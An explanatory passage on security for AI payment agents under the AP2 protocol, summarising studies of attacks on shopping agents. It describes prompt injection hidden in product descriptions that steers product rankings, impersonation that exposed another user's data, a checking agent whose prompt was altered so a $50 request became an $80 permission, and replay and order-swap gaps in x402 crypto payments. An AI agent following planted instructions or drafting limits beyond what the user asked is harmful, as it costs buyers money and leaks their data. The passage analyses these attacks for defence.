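For repeated purchases, the buyer can set a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* also defines limits on the amount of each payment, its frequency and date, the payees and the payment methods. If *S* is the total already spent, *a* the new payment and *B* the budget, the provider approves the payment only if

*S* + *a* ≤ *B*

This would help with the twenty $99 payments that could get past the bakery's original gate. With a budget of $500, the provider would approve five of them, or $495, and refuse the sixth. The agent's own gate could track the same total, but a plugin's code can't bypass a check made by the provider that releases the money. But if the mandate allows payment methods from two providers, each would need to know what the other had approved.

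The protection also depends on someone setting the limits correctly. Constraints are optional in AP2, so a buyer could sign an open mandate with no maximum. The documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment in whole cents, and one sample writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the shorter example would write the bakery's limit as 90.00, and a provider that counts in cents would refuse anything above 90 cents. The opposite mistake is worse, because a provider that read 9000 as dollars would allow a $9,000 payment.

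### Steering the agent before anyone signs

A mandate can't protect a buyer from bad advice about what to buy. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested this on a shopping system they built to version 0.1, with the user present. It had four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant, the processor and the credential provider, and all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used the same task, buying basketball shoes for outdoor use, and all the data was synthetic. They ran 10 trials in each of three conditions:

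| Condition | Result in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| No attack | No irrelevant product ranked first |
| Instructions hidden in a product description | The attacker's product ranked first in 10 |
| A user asking for other people's data | Another account's data exposed in 2 |

In six of the ten ranking attacks, the result clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the hidden instructions was less certain.

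These trials are better evidence of whether the attacks can work than of how often they would. Two exposures in 10 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and the study covered only one model and one shopping task. The user would still have had to approve the cart, and Debi and colleagues measured the product's ranking, not whether real people would have bought it.

Version 0.2 doesn't prevent hidden instructions in product descriptions, but a precise open mandate can limit their effect. If the bakery's owner names one model of scale, an honest shop will refuse an order for another, but a manipulated recommendation can pass every check if she permits any kitchen scale under $90.

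Exposing data is a different kind of failure. In one case, a user claimed to be someone else, and the system retrieved that person's data without verifying the claim. As in the experiments where agents used another person's login, the system needed to take the user's identity from an authenticated session. Signing the later payment would not have helped, because the data had already leaked.

### A $50 request that became an $80 permission

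Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked for weaknesses in version 0.2 more systematically. They divided a purchase into five phases: preparing keys and identities, assembling the order, signing, checking and paying, and keeping records. They distinguished five kinds of deployment, from one agent on each side to marketplaces and systems where buyer and seller share a tool server. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight of them high in at least one kind of deployment.

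In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shop claims in its terms that the user may need to authorise up to $80, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. A second agent is supposed to warn about such differences, but a change to its prompt makes it accept them if they seem justified. The shopping agent therefore drafts a permission for $80 with no restriction on the payee. The user sees no warning, accepts the explanation and approves the permission, and the shop charges $80.

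Every signature in this example is valid, but the signatures show only that someone with the right key authorised the record and that nobody altered it afterwards. The agent could still have drafted the wrong limits, or the user could have misunderstood them. Aviv and colleagues recommend having fixed code compare the proposed maximum with the user's own figure, which would have caught the change from $50 to $80. Their scenario assumed that the user approved the higher limit, so it doesn't show how many people would have noticed the change.

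The records could count against a manipulated buyer. According to AP2's documentation, a card network can compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the details of a dispute to help decide who is responsible. This helps a buyer who received the wrong item. But if misleading terms led a buyer to sign an $80 permission, the same record supports the shop's claim that she agreed to it.

Other demonstrations targeted the systems around the mandates. In one, several merchants used the same credential provider, which stored approvals without recording which merchant each belonged to. One merchant could therefore obtain payment tokens for a rival's customers, and the log would show only that the shared platform had issued them. The same missing tenant check leaked documents in Arceo and Narsing's experiment. In another demonstration, the buyer, seller and credential provider shared a layer of tools,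 and a competitor's tool server received enough information about live purchases to request operations reserved for the credential provider. An attacker could also trick a carelessly written agent into falling back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer defences against replay.

These ratings are not estimates of how often attacks will happen. Each score is the average of two ten-point scales, one for ordinary software severity and one for features of agents such as autonomy and tool use, multiplied by 0.97. For manipulated context before signing, this gives

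(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

The high band starts at 7.0, and the scores assume the operator has added no protections. Eight independent raters matched the severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings.

Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible under the conditions they chose, but not that any particular company is vulnerable. They also wrote a scanner for AP2 systems, which found 14 of the 18 weaknesses tested across four versions of their system.

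### What a crypto wallet signs

A card issuer can restrict a payment token to one merchant, amount and expiry date, then check all three before money moves. A public blockchain has no issuer to do this. As You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, explain, the program that runs a digital currency checks only the fields that the wallet signed, and it never receives the mandate. They call the resulting difference the *authority gap*:

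Gap = Redeemable(σ) \ Allowed(*M*)

Here σ is the signed payment and *M* is the mandate. The gap is everything that someone holding σ could make the blockchain accept but that *M* does not allow.

They studied this gap mainly in x402, Coinbase's protocol for paying over web requests. An agent requests a web resource, such as a page or data, and the server replies with status code 402, the price, the recipient and a time limit. The agent then sends a signed payment in a *stablecoin*, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. A third party called a *facilitator* checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain. In a sample of 26,653 stablecoin payments, You and colleagues could read the details of 23,156, nearly all of them submitted by known x402 facilitators. The median of these payments was about half a cent. AP2 has an extension for paying through x402.

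You et al. tested nine kinds of violation against 12 ways of authorising a payment, using local copies of deployed currency programs where these existed. All 31,800 trials matched their predictions. Repeating a combination never changed the outcome, so they recommend treating the trials as 106 separate checks. The standard x402 payment fixed the recipient, amount and deadline, but not who could submit the payment or which order it was for.

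In the sample, 98.7% of payments used a form that anyone with a copy of the signature could submit. A thief couldn't redirect the money, but could submit the payment first and make the facilitator's attempt fail, or hold the payment back until near the deadline. Someone could also present one payment as settling a different order at the same price, unless the merchant tracked which payment belonged to which request. The study measured these opportunities and didn't look for actual abuse.

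One fix is to include a hash of the order's terms in the payment that the wallet signs. Swapping orders succeeded in all 300 trials without the hash and in none with it. Limiting who may submit the payment is harder. For an ordinary merchant account with a separate facilitator, it requires an intermediary program that receives the money and forwards it. The MetaMask wallet then displayed that program's address instead of the merchant's, making it harder for users to check whom they were paying. The version of this program built by You et al. added about $0.0002 to each payment, which is small for an $80 order but noticeable for a half-cent order.

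### What this changes for tenants and plugins

The postmark-mcp plugin changed a request after the owner had approved it. AP2 addresses this weakness for purchases, because a plugin that turned $80 into $800 would break the signature or exceed the signed limit. A plugin that could use the agent's private key could create its own closed mandates, but only within limits the owner had signed, which is much safer than giving the plugin the owner's card number. Text from a plugin can still influence which product the agent chooses and what limits it proposes.

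The protocol also makes some stolen credentials less useful, because a thief can do much less with a token that works for one order than with the long-lasting tokens taken in the Context.ai and Drift thefts. But the credential provider still holds many buyers' payment methods, and a missing tenant check there can expose them, as in the demonstration with rival merchants.

If the accountant's ten clients each sign with their own credential, the garage can't approve a payment from the bakery's card. But her agent may hold open mandates from all ten clients, and AP2 leaves the agent to choose which one to use. Suppose the bakery and the garage have each authorized the purchase of a box of printer paper from the same shop for up to $90. If the agent orders the garage's paper under the bakery's mandate, every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, so the bakery is charged. The accountant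 could prevent this by giving each client a separate agent key and separate storage for its mandates, so that the garage's session can't use the bakery's mandate.

AP2 also requires the seller to sign the order, so her suppliers would need software that supports the protocol before she could use it to pay their invoices. If the flour mill had such software, a fraudulent invoice with another account number would be less dangerous, because the payee would have to be on the list the client signed. The protocol doesn't cover email, so an agent could still email the bakery's payroll to a stranger.

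A directory that excludes payment plugins, as Anthropic's does, might one day accept those that require signed mandates, but there is little experience so far to support such a change. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment services, and Debi, Aviv and their colleagues ran all their attacks in systems they built for testing.
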